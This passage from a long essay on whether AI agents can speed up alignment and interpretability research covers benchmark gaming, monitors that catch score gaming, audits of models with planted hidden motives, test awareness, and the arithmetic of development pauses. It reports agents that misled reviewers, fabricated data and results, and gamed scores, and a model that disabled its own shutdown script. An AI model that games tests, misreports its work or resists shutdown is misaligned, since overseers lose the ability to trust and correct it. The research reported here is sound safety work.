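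In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. If agents can align their successors this quickly and with so little data, safety research could keep up with much faster progress. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced the 65% score, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training that a frontier model gets.

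### What "well-characterized" leaves out

A failure is well-characterized if researchers know it exists, can say what behaviour counts as an instance, and have a test that measures it. An agent has nothing to optimise when a failure is new or was so rare in weaker models that nobody wrote a benchmark for it. The most dangerous failures of future models may well be of this kind.

Other failures may appear only when a model has been working on its own for days. An agent that needs half an hour per method can try 96 methods in 48 hours, but only one if it takes two days to check whether the failure is still there. More agents can test more methods in parallel, but each still has to wait two days for a result it can learn from. Chen and colleagues are concerned that this delay may make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

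A benchmark can also miss the failure it is supposed to measure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated evaluations found no severe misalignment in an intermediate version of a model. The same version had a strong tendency to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in reality. An agent assigned to improve those evaluation scores would have had no reason to correct that tendency.

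### How good results can add up to a wrong conclusion

Before a company releases a model or lets it do research, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that automated research could lead people to make the wrong decision with confidence, even if no agent is sabotaging the work. The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is right, as with a proof or a working program, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a photo shows a bus, but problems arise with those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

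Alignment research can't avoid these tasks, because nobody can safely give a powerful model the opportunity to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or small models deliberately made to misbehave, and have to judge how much the results imply about the powerful model.

Agents learn from human approval, among other things. Where reviewers judge badly, training rewards work that looks right, and the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that saves a test for hidden goals under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it. (A scheming model secretly pursues a goal of its own.)

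Researchers can also make errors when they combine results that are each correct. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is scheming. It runs ten tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 30% of the time, and the model passes them all. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass all ten about six times in a million, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 700,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption about how scheming models behave, in which case none of them works. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 40. A company that overlooked the shared assumption would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 16,000.

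Bowkis and colleagues think automated research will suffer from shared assumptions more than human research does, because copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, and because they can produce far more studies than anyone can compare. In physics or medicine, a wrong conclusion eventually leads to a failed prediction or treatment, and people correct it. But an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

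The argument is about mistakes that people don't notice. If people still review the important results and notice a recurring mistake, they can correct it in every copy of the agent at once.

### What the experiments say about this argument

The weak-supervision experiment supports part of this claim. The agents found flaws in the scoring that its designers had missed, as one would expect from strong optimisation. In mathematics and programming, some of the agents' shortcuts also worked on unseen test problems, because those problems had the same flaw. A near-perfect score of 0.97 would also have been a poor guide to the benefit for Claude Sonnet 4.

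But the researchers did find out. They could read the agents' methods, which Wen and colleagues report took far less time than inventing them would have. They could also check a score on a new model. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of check makes fixing known failures comparatively safe to automate, since benchmarks chosen in advance show whether a fix works. That is reasonable if the claim is only that a certain behaviour became less frequent on certain tests. Whether the model is now safe to release is still a fuzzy judgement, which the experiment leaves to people.

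The experiment also has the kind of shared blind spot that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and afterwards searched the records for cheating. Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from detected cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

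Neither experiment tests the central claim. Testing it would require agents to carry out a complete safety assessment on a question where someone already knows the right answer.

### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how agents do when they have no score to raise. In the study, agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished papers, and researchers who had written those papers graded the results. One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outscored the 28 researchers, and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and their own chips.

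The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but both papers were clear rejections, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and it finished with almost two thirds of its model budget unspent. Automated reviews pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised. The agents added caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the study, as they needed to do.

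The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had nearly all the same problems, so the cause was probably not specific to Claude. Stronger models have appeared since, so this result could soon be out of date. Still, the same model that did very well when people had decided what to measure did very badly when it had to decide for itself.

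Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, studied that decision more closely in October. They had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds, with varying amounts of human direction. A useful benchmark has to be valid and also hard for current models, so lower scores are better. One of the benchmarks asks whether a scientist's reply to a peer reviewer really answers the criticism:

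| Human direction | Score of Muse Spark 1.1 | Score of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent also chose the subject) | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

Without help, the agent made a benchmark that current models could almost completely solve. Giving the agent one sentence of advice barely changed Muse Spark's score on the benchmark, but giving it detailed instructions halved that score. The difference was smaller on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed. Claude Opus 5 scored 91 on the version made with one sentence of advice and 84 on the version made with detailed instructions. Advice during the work also helped. When progress on a third benchmark stalled, Li and colleagues continued the work once with three concrete human suggestions and once without. Muse Spark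 scored 64 on the version made with the suggestions and 88 on the version made without them.

These are mostly single runs, and part of the benefit came from sources that people had selected rather than from their judgement about what to measure. Muse Spark also judged whether the benchmarks were valid. Even so, the result helps explain why human ideas made no difference in the experiment on ten failures, where people had already made the important decisions by choosing the failures and the benchmarks, and the agents only had to find a method. METR's staff also saw agents struggle with such decisions, and found none of the models' evaluation designs useful.

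### Catching agents that game the score

If people can't read everything the agents do, they need other models to read it for them. Li and colleagues tested how well this works on 169 records of AI research runs that contain score gaming. The agent gamed its score unprompted in 41 of them, and the researchers used a model to insert the offending commands into honest runs for the other 128. The monitoring model has to name the exact command that games the score. A typical record is over a million characters long and contains only one such command out of 264.

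The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands in an average record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were offending. Its F1 score, which is high only if both figures are high, was 64.9 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8, which looked for cheating in the experiment on ten failures, found 55% of the offending commands.

The 2.4% cheating rate is best read as a minimum, but it should not be scaled up by the figure above. Naming the exact command is harder than noticing that something in a run is suspicious, and Chen and colleagues searched the records piece by piece. Li and colleagues also noticed in early trials that agents rarely gamed the score when their instructions explicitly forbade it.

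### Which tasks agents can take over, and what more time adds

On this evidence, a safety team can already let agents search for ways to reduce a known failure if it has several good benchmarks and keeps at least one hidden. Agents can also do the engineering for almost any experiment and repeat a promising method on other models. People still need to inspect the winning methods and test them on new data. A few extra months matter relatively little for this work because a search takes days, its gains level off, and a team short of time can often buy more chips.

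Agents can't yet reliably choose what to measure, recognise that a line of research has failed, or decide what results imply about a model's safety. Extra time matters more for these tasks because adding agents doesn't replace it. A person who spent an hour reading about each of the 1,601 methods from the August experiment would need about 40 working weeks. Not all of them need to be read, but someone has to decide which ones do. Extra time also allows for experiments that take weeks to run, and it lets people observe new kinds of misbehaviour in models already in use and build tests for them before the next model is released.

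How much a delay reduces the risk depends on what people check during it. In the example with ten tests, suppose a team spends three extra months looking for a false assumption shared by the tests, and would find it half the time if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the tests share a false assumption falls from 10% to about 5%, and the remaining risk that the model is scheming falls from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 80. Agents could run another hundred tests in the same three months, but if those tests relied on the same assumption, the risk would still be about 1 in 40.

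## What agents speed up in interpretability and what they do not

A computer can score only some of the steps in an interpretability project. To find out what happens inside a model when it falsely reports fixing a bug, a researcher has to choose which behaviour to explain, get access to the model's internal activity, build a tool for reading it, form a hypothesis, test it by changing that activity, and judge whether the explanation is right. Agents now do much of the work between getting access and judging the explanation.

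### Choosing a behaviour and getting access

People usually choose which behaviour to study, although an agent can suggest candidates. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire told its agent to look for interesting patterns inside a model trained on DNA. *You and Your Research Agent* reports that the agent found a pattern that responds to a particular kind of gene. Goodfire's researchers had already described that pattern in a paper, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would have seen the importance of an unpublished one.

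The researcher then needs the model's weights (its parameters). Anyone who has them can run the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model reads and writes. Someone who uses a model through a website sees only the text it produces, and no coding agent can change that. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

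### Building the tool

Raw activations are hard to read because a single number in them usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large collection:

activation ≈ fixed offset + (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

For any given word, almost all the strengths are zero. Many features match a concept that people recognise, such as Portuguese text.

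A newer tool produces sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

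variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error of always guessing the average activation).

Their finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

A coding agent can write and debug the training code for either tool, but the speed of the chips still limits how fast the training runs. The score of a natural language autoencoder also rises only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 adds 0.1 to the score, adding another 0.1 requires a total of 100,000 steps.

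Improving a score may also be of little use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on making their reconstructions more accurate. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits that in the first six months it learned little about whether sparse autoencoders could do what it hoped. Agents could have improved reconstruction accuracy much faster without answering that question.

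### Forming hypotheses

Automation has gone furthest in labelling features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes early work from 2023 in which researchers gave a language model examples that activated a neuron or feature and had it write a description. This made very large collections of features usable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 250 working years to label them. Nobody would have done that by hand, so the labels, like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, are mostly additional work rather than time saved.

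Agents can also look for the feature that matches a given concept. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts and collections of 131,072 features from Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The agents wrote test texts, saw which features became active, and chose one feature per concept. The benchmark then measured whether that feature was more active on new texts that expressed the concept than on confusingly similar or unrelated ones. For Portuguese, the similar texts included English texts about the language. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, which means its features were more active on the right text in about 96% of pairs of one text that expressed the concept and one that didn't. The experts' features scored 98.9, or over 99% of pairs.

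### Testing a hypothesis by changing the model

A feature that is active on Portuguese text might have no effect on what the model writes. To find out, researchers add it to the activations while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + chosen strength × feature direction.

They call this steering. If the model switches to Portuguese, the feature at least influences the choice of language. Subtracting the direction suppresses the feature, as in the false bug reports example.

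The agents in the same experiment did much worse on this test. Steering with the best agent's features achieved 31.5% of the largest possible increase in how well the output matched the concept, compared with 57.8% for the experts' features. The gap probably exaggerates the experts' advantage, because the agents could measure only activity and couldn't try steering before choosing, while some of the experts' features came from a public set of steering examples. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements, which a better interface wouldn't necessarily fix.

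Other agents carry out such tests themselves. A circuit is a group of components in a model that perform a task together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small models built from known programs, so the researchers knew what every component did. An agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, intervened to check, and tried again if the check failed.

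At best, agents put 79% of components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common category, and identified 83% of the models' overall tasks. Their written descriptions of the components were weaker, averaging at most 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually began with sensible hypotheses but went wrong in testing them, because their plans were incomplete, their code crashed or they left a question unresolved. Between 52% and 93% of the code ran without errors, depending on the model, so part of the problem is ordinary programming and will probably disappear.

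### Why judging is the hard stage

Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a description of a model's activations is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to describe Claude Opus 4.6's activations halfway through a rhyming couplet, and the description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the line then ended on "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence of planning, but the same description also mentioned a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the poem.

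Anyone can catch the invented jacket by reading the poem, but nobody can directly check the tool's report that a model privately suspects a test. The researchers checked such reports indirectly, for example by making tests more realistic, and the reported suspicion generally fell as expected. They think the tool detects something real, but they don't claim that a reported rate of 20% means the model is suspicious 20% of the time. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the tool found suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each long response.

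Occasionally an explanation leads to something people can inspect. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which only the questions had been translated. An explanation of why a model lies about a bug may not lead to anything people can inspect.

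Explanations published by human experts are not a reliable standard for grading agents either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on circuits from six published analyses, and its explanations looked competitive with the experts'. But one component that the experts had described as attending to the previous word attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of cases, so an agent that disagreed with them may have been right. The agent's underlying model could also recite one of the circuits from memory, including each component's position, but had not mentioned this while analysing it.

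Agents also introduce errors. Goodfire's agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked them, described poor results as meaningful, or accepted a suspicious accuracy of 100%. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run experiments when their code showed they hadn't, and argues that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation is partly automated too.

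For now, people have to do much of the checking, as in other automated research. If a researcher can check ten explanations a week and 60% of the agents' explanations are right, the researcher confirms about six a week, whether the agents produce twenty or two thousand. More accurate agents could raise that to at most ten a week, while each extra week adds another six.

### Tests with a planted secret

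Researchers can check whether an audit finds the right answer by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking someone else to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, so stronger agents may do better.

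The agent identified 35.5% of the secrets by chatting with the models, and 58.0% with a tool that generated many different text openings for the models to continue. Tools that read or changed the models' internal activity helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one tool, meant to steer the models towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't help the agent, because it rarely used them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The scoring was also generous, since it counted a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, whereas in a real audit someone would have to find out which guess was correct.

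In another Anthropic test, an agent must discover a model's single hidden motive. The model does whatever it thinks the automated grader used in its training would reward, including the grader's known mistakes, so it puts chocolate into every recipe. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) reports that an agent found the motive 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one right answer about 75% of the time, but wrong answers could still outnumber right ones.

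Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and under 3% of the time without it. The rate with the tool is no higher than in 2025, but success in the earlier work depended on access to the training data that planted the motive the agents were looking for. The new agents succeeded without that data, as an auditor would have to if no particular data had caused the problem.

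Less secretive models are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The three saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

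The answer key for models with planted behaviours can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models in which only seven clearly showed their documented behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the original model did. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been partly right. Detection also depends on how the behaviour was planted. With its best tool, the AuditBench agent caught over 80% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but far fewer of those that had learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind a naturally misaligned model would resemble more.

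### Amodei's race and the 2027 target

Amodei argued in his 2025 essay that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He said he would bet on researchers having a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If democracies had a lead of one or two years over their rivals, he wrote, spending part of it on interpretability could determine whether reliable diagnosis was possible in time. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

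That year is less than four weeks away, and success rates of 12% to 15% on a planted motive are far from reliable detection. Still, Anthropic uses interpretability much more than it used to. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, interpretability has become an important part of the company's alignment assessments, and all recent system cards (the reports published with new models) include evidence from it. In the same update, Anthropic retired its broader alignment goal in its current form while it considers which goals would work best. None of the roadmap's remaining dated goals is about interpretability.

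Researchers outside the company also see a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

### Full understanding or useful tools

How much a few months could narrow this gap depends on what researchers are trying to achieve. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety and measures progress on a proxy task, a smaller task that people can already test. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was one of the field's founders, and in Robert Wiblin's interview with him, the field's most ambitious vision is described as "probably dead".

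*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the change with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and subtracted its activations on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they then subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it worked, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In Nanda's view, years of work on more elaborate methods had contributed nothing to this result.

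Sometimes the team can explain a model's behavior without looking inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

The team tries to learn within two weeks whether an idea works and drops it if there are no signs of success. At that pace, three extra months allow about six attempts in a row, and one good result could improve the safety tests of the next model. Agents can shorten the attempts and run several at once, so a team that works this way gains more from each extra month, as long as it can check the results.

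Six months matter less if the goal is to understand a model completely. In 2025, Amodei expected the less demanding goal of reliable diagnosis to take five to ten years, and six months is 5% to 10% of that. If agents made the whole field twice as fast, six months would still cover only 10% to 20% of the work. A delay that short would determine whether researchers succeed only if they were already close, although Amodei points out that partial advances help too.

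The case for pragmatic work is weaker if its results don't last. The team concedes that much of the field's work transfers poorly, and some of its members want more basic science. One commenter on the announcement objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the related criticism that work survives if it beats simpler methods on a measured task, even if it explains nothing. If the critics are right, researchers could spend a slowdown producing many fixes for current models and little that would work on a model at the danger level.

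A pause can also hold back research. Nanda notes that studying how models recognise tests became possible only once models were capable enough to recognise them. A team that still has unexplained behaviour to study in existing models loses little by waiting for the next model, but it can't study behaviour that hasn't appeared yet.

### Whether tools for open models could catch up

Much of the evidence above comes from models well behind the frontier. Tan and colleagues used Gemma 2, and the AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. Outsiders can still start quickly because the feature collections for Gemma 2 are public and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models. A slowdown would give them time to test these tools thoroughly and adapt them to newer open models.

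If only the leading companies slowed down, open models would also move closer to the frontier, and results from them would be more relevant. If open-model developers slowed down equally, the gap would stay about the same. Either way, someone with the closed model's weights would still have to apply the method to it. That can be expensive even for insiders, which is partly why Google DeepMind's team began the shutdown investigation with Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning rather than methods that use its internal activity.

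Months of delay are therefore a poor substitute for access to frontier models. An outside team studying whether a particular frontier model has suspicions that don't appear in its output would learn more from a few weeks with its activations than from another half year with Gemma 2. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the kind of access it has promised outside evaluators. Companies could widen access without slowing down, but a slowdown would give evaluators more time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

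### Rebuilding the tools for each new model

A new model has different internal activity, so researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder or natural language autoencoder for it. Even on the same model, a sparse autoencoder can learn different features when training starts from different random numbers, which Barez and colleagues list as a known problem. The code and general method carry over, and agents can repeat much of the procedure. Simple tools, such as a steering direction that needs only a pair of prompts, also have the advantage of being quick to recompute.

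Some choices, such as which layer of a model to read, still need judgement. In the test with the hidden motive, a natural language autoencoder revealed the motive from a layer just before the middle of the model, but not from a layer two thirds of the way through. The researchers could tell that the later layer was a bad choice because they knew what they were looking for. On a new model without a planted secret, an auditor who found nothing wouldn't know whether the model was harmless or the layer was wrong.

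Suppose researchers need four weeks to rebuild and recheck a tool for each new frontier model. If a new model arrives every 13 weeks, they can use the finished tool for nine of them, or 69% of the time. If a slowdown stretches the interval to 26 weeks, they can use it for 22, or 85%. If agents cut the four weeks of work to one, these shares rise to 92% and 96%, so the slowdown adds much less. In this example, the slowdown adds nothing if companies release models just as often but make each one a smaller improvement.

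## How to calculate what a delay adds to safety research

Coding agents change both how much safety research people get done in a month and how many months pass before frontier models reach the danger level. A calculation of what a delay adds has to include both effects.

### Work done at each level of capability

Suppose frontier models pass through a series of capability levels and become dangerous at the last one. The safety work done at each level equals the amount researchers do per month with the agents they have then, multiplied by the number of months developers need to reach the next level. Adding up the work done at every level before the last gives the total done before models become dangerous.

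In symbols, let c be the level of capability, s(c) the safety work done per month at that level, and v(c) the speed at which capability advances. Crossing a small interval dc takes dc/v(c) months, so

total safety work = ∫ s(c)/v(c) dc,

from today's capability to the danger level. Better agents raise both s and v, which push the total in opposite directions. A slowdown lowers v.

### A worked example

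This example uses illustrative numbers. One unit is the safety work the field would do in a month without coding agents, and the remaining increase in AI capability has three equal stages. Without agents, each stage takes six months, so researchers do 18 units in total. A three-month delay adds 3 units, or 17%, whichever stage it falls in.

With agents, the stages last six, four and two months, and the rate of safety work rises from 1.5 to 3 to 6:

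| Stage | Months | Units per month | Units done | Added by a three-month delay in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 (14%) |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 (27%) |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 (55%) |
| Total | 12 | | 33 | |

The rate of 1.5 is at the low end of the earlier estimate for today's agents, while 3 and 6 are guesses about later ones. If developers instead moved through all three stages 20% more slowly, the stages would take 15 months and the total would rise by 25%.

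Agents can therefore make a month of delay add much more safety research. In this example they help safety research somewhat more than capability research, but the result also holds if they speed up both equally. Suppose they make both three times as fast during a stage that used to take six months. The stage now takes two months and researchers do three units of safety work a month, so the total is still six units. But an extra month in that stage adds three units instead of one. So Nick, the commenter who thinks six more months might now decide the outcome, doesn't have to believe that agents speed up safety research more.

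The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supplied the basic case for wanting more time, makes the same point without the arithmetic. He argues that automating alignment research helps a lot because human researchers are scarce and slow, but that even if AIs do most or all of the work, how much time they have still matters. In the example, if developers crossed the third stage in a day, which is how long Samuel Hammond expects steps in capability to take under full automation, researchers would have to work 360 times as fast as they did without agents to complete the same 12 units.

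The calculation also assumes that safety researchers keep their agents during the delay. If a slowdown took the agents away, the three months in the last stage would add 3 units instead of 18, and people working alone would need a year and a half to produce 18. Carlsmith therefore argues that any scheme for restraining AI development has to leave enough computing power, and access to sufficiently capable models, for automated alignment research.

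### What the company does with its chips

The economist Li Gan (2026) does similar accounting in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with a smooth curve instead of three stages. The scenario begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with one that beats top human experts at practically everything. Capability research becomes 28 times as fast over that period, so models cross the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. A three-month delay during those months would double the time researchers have with those models. Most of the inputs are another group's judgements or illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

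In Gan's main scenario, however, a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge whether the models are weak or strong. Three extra months then add 17%, as in the example without agents. The difference between 17% and 55% depends on how much safety research speeds up as models improve, which nobody has measured for future models. Amodei has argued that current models already make the research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could rely on.

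The scenario is more useful for comparing ways to spend a delay. The company normally gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Gan assumes that half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power, because they can learn it by studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the computing power they get:

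speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%).

A pause in capability research frees half the company's chips, and the formula shows how much depends on where they go:

| Use of computing power during a three-month pause | Equivalent in normal months of safety research |
|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 1.5 |
| Safety research keeps its 5% | 3 |
| Safety research also gets the capability researchers' 50% | 6.5 |
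| Safety research gets everything | 8.2 |

On these assumptions, three months with the capability researchers' chips add slightly more to safety research than a year in which all the chips serve customers. A proposal that specifies only the length of a pause leaves out how the chips will be used, which matters just as much.

By the same formula, the company could learn 17% more in the original 18 months, without a delay, by raising the safety share from 5% to about 9%. That seems a smaller sacrifice than holding back every new model for three months. But larger gains would take disproportionately more computing power, because 20 times as much makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Both the square root and the 5% are assumptions, and a company whose safety researchers already have plenty of chips would gain less.

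### When more work brings less progress

Progress grows more slowly than work because researchers usually try the best ideas first. If progress grows with the square root of work, 55% more work brings 24% more progress. The delay in the first stage brings only 7% more progress, and the delay without agents brings 8%.

If progress grows with the square root of work, returns diminish fairly slowly. Six extra months in the third stage would bring 45% more progress, nearly twice the gain from three months. If progress instead grew with the logarithm of work, as a natural language autoencoder's score does with training steps, 55% more work would bring only about a fifth of the gain from a tenfold increase.

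In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom assumes that the rate of safety progress depends on the stage of AI development. Before the system that ultimately matters exists, safety researchers make moderate progress by studying its precursors. Once they can study the system itself, they get a "safety windfall": very rapid progress for weeks or months, followed by fast progress for about a year. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier pace and, after several more years, becomes very slow. If that is right, the first few months of a delay that starts when the system becomes available add far more to safety research than the same number of months later in the delay. Bostrom chose this pattern because it is plausible, but he has no data to support it.

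Work can also lose value as models change. Interpretability researchers already have to rebuild their tools for each new model. Suppose half of all earlier safety work becomes useless whenever models enter a new stage. Then only about 20 of the 33 units in the example are still useful at the end. The three months in the first stage now add 1.1 useful units, or 6%, while those in the third still add 18, or 89%. Gan tests a milder version, in which half of what researchers know at the start becomes useless over the whole climb.

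### When developers catch up afterwards

A company that collects chips during a pause can make up much of the delay afterwards. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. The equations imply that a three-month pause at the start postpones the end of the climb by only 1.1 months if the company then gives capability research its usual 50%. A pause that starts in month 15 postpones the end by 2.6 months, because the company has less time to catch up.

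A pause can reduce the total amount of safety research if the company later hurries to make up the time. In the worked example, a three-month pause in the first stage adds 4.5 units, but making up just one of those months by shortening the third stage loses 6 units, because the agents are best in the third stage and worst in the first.

A company can avoid this by limiting capability research after the pause as well. With three months' growth in computing power, it can follow its original path exactly three months late by giving capability research about 35% of its chips instead of 50%. Gan calls this replaying the original path. The company can use the freed 15% for safety research or for customers. Any agreement on a pause would need a rule like this for what happens when the pause ends.

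### When a rival sets the deadline

The calculation so far assumes that nobody else can reach the danger level first. Now suppose a rival will reach it in month 12, whatever the leading company does. Without a slowdown, the leading company does 33 units of safety work by then. If it freezes its capabilities for three months after the first stage, it does only 22.5 units: 9 in the first stage, 4.5 during the freeze, and 9 in the remaining three months, which fall in the second stage. The freeze gains no time, and for five of the last six months the researchers work with weaker agents than they would otherwise have had.

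A freeze after the second stage loses less research and leaves a total of 27 units. But even the full 33 units protect nobody unless the rival uses the results. A company that slows down alone would therefore do well to publish its safety research, and Carlsmith notes that even a company that drops out of the race can keep publishing it.

The outlook is better for a company with a lead, which is the time its competitors would need to reach its current capability. Suppose a cautious company, or a group of them, is three months ahead. It advances as fast as its competitors to keep its lead, stops just short of the danger level, and spends the whole lead on safety research. At the third-stage rate, it gains 18 units. If it also moves its capability researchers' chips to safety research, and Gan's formula holds, it gains about 39, more than in the preceding twelve months.

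Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. A company can do it without anyone else's agreement, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If every company races to build a lead to burn later, they may all end up without much of one.

The plan also requires the company to recognise the danger level before crossing it, and to have tests and well-defined problems ready for its agents when it stops. If competitors steal the model, the company loses its lead at once. Keeping the model unreleased protects the lead but gives up the income that pays for staying ahead. A company that is more careful than its competitors before reaching the danger level will have lost part of its lead by the time it gets there.

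How long a rival needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped depends partly on how quickly algorithms improve. Carlsmith starts from a 2024 estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years. If AI-assisted research cut the halving time to four months, the rival would need only about 13 months. But algorithms might improve more slowly if a pause also left researchers with fewer chips for experiments.

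Gan represents the rival as a fixed limit on delay, so no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. A company that falls 15 months behind its full-speed schedule early on and then catches up has still broken the limit, because the rival could have overtaken it in between. How large the actual leads are, and how much of them the proposed measures would use up, are separate questions.

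### Steps that more agents can't shorten

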